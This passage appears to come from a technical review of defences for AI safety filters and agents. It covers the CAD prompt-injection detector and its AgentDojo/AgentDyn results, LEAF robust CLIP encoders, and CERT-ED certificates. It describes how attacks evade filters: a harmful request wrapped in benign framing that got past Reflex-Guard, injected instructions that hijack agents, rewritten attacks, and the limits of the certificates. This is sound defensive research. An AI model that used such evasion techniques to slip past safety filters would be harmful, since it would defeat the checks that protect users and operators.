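The results differed by model type. Training on inserted content reduced the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2% for a reranker, a model that reads the query and the passage together. The reranker may have done better than the retriever because it can identify which sentence is unrelated to the query, while a retriever has to embed the passage without access to the query. The two also started from different pretrained models, which could account for some of the gap. Among rerankers, stronger training on simple character and word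 changes tended to make inserted sentences more successful, so protection against one attack can weaken protection against another.

Inserted content is probably the more important case for safety filters. The framed prompts that got past Reflex-Guard surrounded a harmful request with benign text and didn't need unusual tokens. However, these retrievers learned not to raise a passage's score when someone adds irrelevant text, whereas a filter would have to learn not to lower a prompt's harm score when someone adds benign text.

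### A detector that uses the surrounding text

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares training a detector on perturbed vectors with training it on rewritten attacks. The detector, CAD, protects AI agents that read outside text such as emails and web pages. CAD classifies each sentence separately and deletes the ones it labels malicious before the agent reads the text.

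A request to transfer money may be normal in an email from a landlord but suspicious in a hotel review, so CAD also uses the context. If φ is the embedding model, q the user's request, d the document and d′ the same document without the sentence, CAD represents the sentence by two vectors placed end to end:

φ(sentence) and φ(q, d) − φ(q, d′)

The difference between the two context embeddings shows how much the sentence changes the context's meaning. A small neural network then turns the resulting 2,048 numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious. The embedding model stays fixed, so CAD is still an embedding filter, although it needs three embeddings for each verdict.

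The researchers tested CAD on two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. The attacker used a language model to rewrite each malicious instruction over several rounds, learning only from how the defended agent behaved. The table shows the share of tasks that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed with no attack and the share of these adaptive attacks that succeeded against it.

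| Defence | α | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| CAD, ordinary training | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| CAD, perturbed vectors | 0.001 | 58.3% | 7.6% | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| CAD, perturbed vectors | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| CAD, perturbed vectors | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
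| CAD, rewritten attacks | 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| CAD, rewritten attacks | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| CAD, rewritten attacks | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The AgentDyn result for the version with ordinary training is probably too favourable. It appears to come from a single run, while the results for the adversarially trained versions are averages of three. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should make CAD delete fewer sentences, yet the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. Random variation of around ten points therefore seems possible.

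Training with α at 0.001 should barely change the detector, so it is probably a better baseline. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 with rewritten attacks reduces attack success from 8.1% to 3.8% on AgentDojo and from 10.4% to 6.5% on AgentDyn. The agent's task completion rate also falls, by about eight percentage points on AgentDojo and less than two on AgentDyn.

Setting α to 0.05 is much less attractive. At that setting, training on rewritten attacks stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completed about 29% fewer tasks than with α at 0.001. Liu and colleagues call this loss modest, which seems generous. With the same detector, the agent completed almost no tasks on AgentDyn. An agent that can hardly do anything is also difficult to hijack, so the low attack success there is weak evidence of how well CAD recognises attacks.

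The two kinds of training gave very similar results for small values of α, with rewritten attacks doing slightly better. Perturbed vectors can therefore be useful even if they match no possible text. The rewrites worked even though they had not been optimised against CAD and the attacks in the test were much stronger.

This success is consistent with the weak results that Tamber and colleagues got from paraphrases, because the two studies used different attacks and training. Tamber and colleagues tested their models mainly against small edits and inserted content, while CAD faced an attacker who rewrote whole instructions. They also trained the model only to score paraphrases alike, whereas CAD's training labeled each rewritten attack as malicious. In both studies, training helped most when it resembled the attack that followed.

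CAD added almost nothing to the agent's running time, but the best α varied a lot between applications. Adversarial training gave large gains with few drawbacks on banking tasks, but on GitHub tasks it had large drawbacks and stopped few additional attacks. CAD can't remove part of a sentence, so when an attacker combines a malicious instruction with a useful one in the same sentence, the agent loses the useful information too. The attacker knew neither the detector nor its threshold, and an attacker with white-box access might do considerably better.

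### Retraining the embedding model itself

CAD's training changes only the classifier. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the embedding model, CLIP. This OpenAI model embeds images and captions in the same space, so that a caption lies near the pictures it describes. Some developers use CLIP to filter image collections or detect sexual content.

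Their method, LEAF, teaches a new text encoder to give an altered sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. If f is the original encoder, g the new one, S a sentence and S′ the altered version that moves the embedding furthest, training minimises

‖f(S) − g(S′)‖²

An encoder trained with LEAF produces embeddings close to the original encoder's, so developers can swap it in without retraining the rest of their system. During training, LEAF changes one character at a time in the text and rejects changes that create a new English word. Without this restriction, the encoder also learned to ignore real differences in meaning, and CLIP became much worse at classifying images.

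Changing only the text encoder raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP at sorting news articles by subject from 44.7% to 60.1% when an attacker could alter one character. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.9% on unaltered articles and from 76.4% to 73.4% on images. In a related experiment, training on random character changes gave about half of the full method's improvement.

Making both the text and image encoders more robust reduced retrieval accuracy more in some models than in others. The share of captions for which the correct image ranked first fell from 49.1% to 48.7% in a smaller version of CLIP, and from 60.6% to 56.0% in the largest version tested on this task.

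LEAF also made it easier to reconstruct a caption from its embedding, raising the share of words recovered from 34.4% to 46.4% in the smaller version. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count this as a benefit because it makes the model easier to interpret. It may be a drawback for operators who store embeddings of private prompts, because someone who steals an embedding can recover more of the text.

LEAF's training covers typing errors but not rewording. The researchers left out word changes because these often alter a sentence's meaning. They also didn't test the method on RAG. LEAF would probably help a safety filter against misspelled attacks, but there is little reason to expect it to help against a fluent benign framing.

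Developers can also leave the embedding model unchanged and add a small network that makes its output more stable. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) did this in *CDAE* to handle ordinary variation in wording, not attacks. When they replaced half of the content words with synonyms, the sentences' new embeddings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals.

A safety filter needs embeddings that change when a text's intent changes but not when only its wording does. Measuring stability tests only the second requirement, and a model that gave every text the same embedding would meet it perfectly. With 90% of the content words removed, the average similarity was still 0.73, even though most of the meaning had presumably gone.

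### What a certificate guarantees

Tests can show that particular attacks fail, but not that every attack would. A robustness certificate mathematically guarantees that no edit within a stated limit will change how a classifier labels a given text. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from malware detection to text. Its limit is a number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one word.

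CERT-ED makes many copies of the text, randomly deletes a large share of the words from each, and classifies every copy. It then assigns the text the most common class. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, an inserted word survives in only about 10% of the copies, so it can change at most about 10% of the classifications.

Let p be the chance of deleting a word, a the winning class's share of the votes and b the runner-up's. With r edits, the winner can lose at most 1 − p^r of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount. The verdict is therefore safe for

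r = ⌊log_p((2 + b − a)/2)⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p at 0.90, a at 0.95 and b at 0.05, r is 5. No attacker can change the verdict on that text with five edits or fewer, however cleverly they choose them. In practice, CERT-ED estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, which was 95% in the experiments.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five collections, including spam emails and unreliable news. The median number of edits it covered ranged from two to eight, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on film reviews, where a single word such as "not" can change the correct answer.

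The formula also shows why the guarantees are so small. When CERT-ED deletes 90% of the words, its guarantee can cover at most six edits, even if every copy votes the same way. The median guarantee for the spam emails had already reached that limit. To cover 50 edits, CERT-ED would have to delete about 98.6% of the words. An average email in that collection has 228 words, so each copy would keep only about three, too few for any classifier to judge the email reliably.

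The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a prompt freely, which can easily take more than eight edits, or one who adds a benign framing of 100 words, which takes 100. It also applies to wrong verdicts, so if the filter accepts a malicious text, it is guaranteed to accept every close variant too.

CERT-ED treats the underlying classifier as a black box, so an operator could presumably use it with an embedding filter. But it needed 1,000 copies of each text for the verdict and 4,000 more for the guarantee. Even if the operator processed many copies at once, the filter would lose much of the speed that makes it attractive.

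Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors like CAD might be certified against small changes to a vector, since training on perturbed vectors worked. Such a certificate could guarantee that the detector gives the same verdict for every embedding within a certain distance of a known attack. The operator would still have to show that all rewordings of the attack stay within that distance, which the embedding model does not guarantee.
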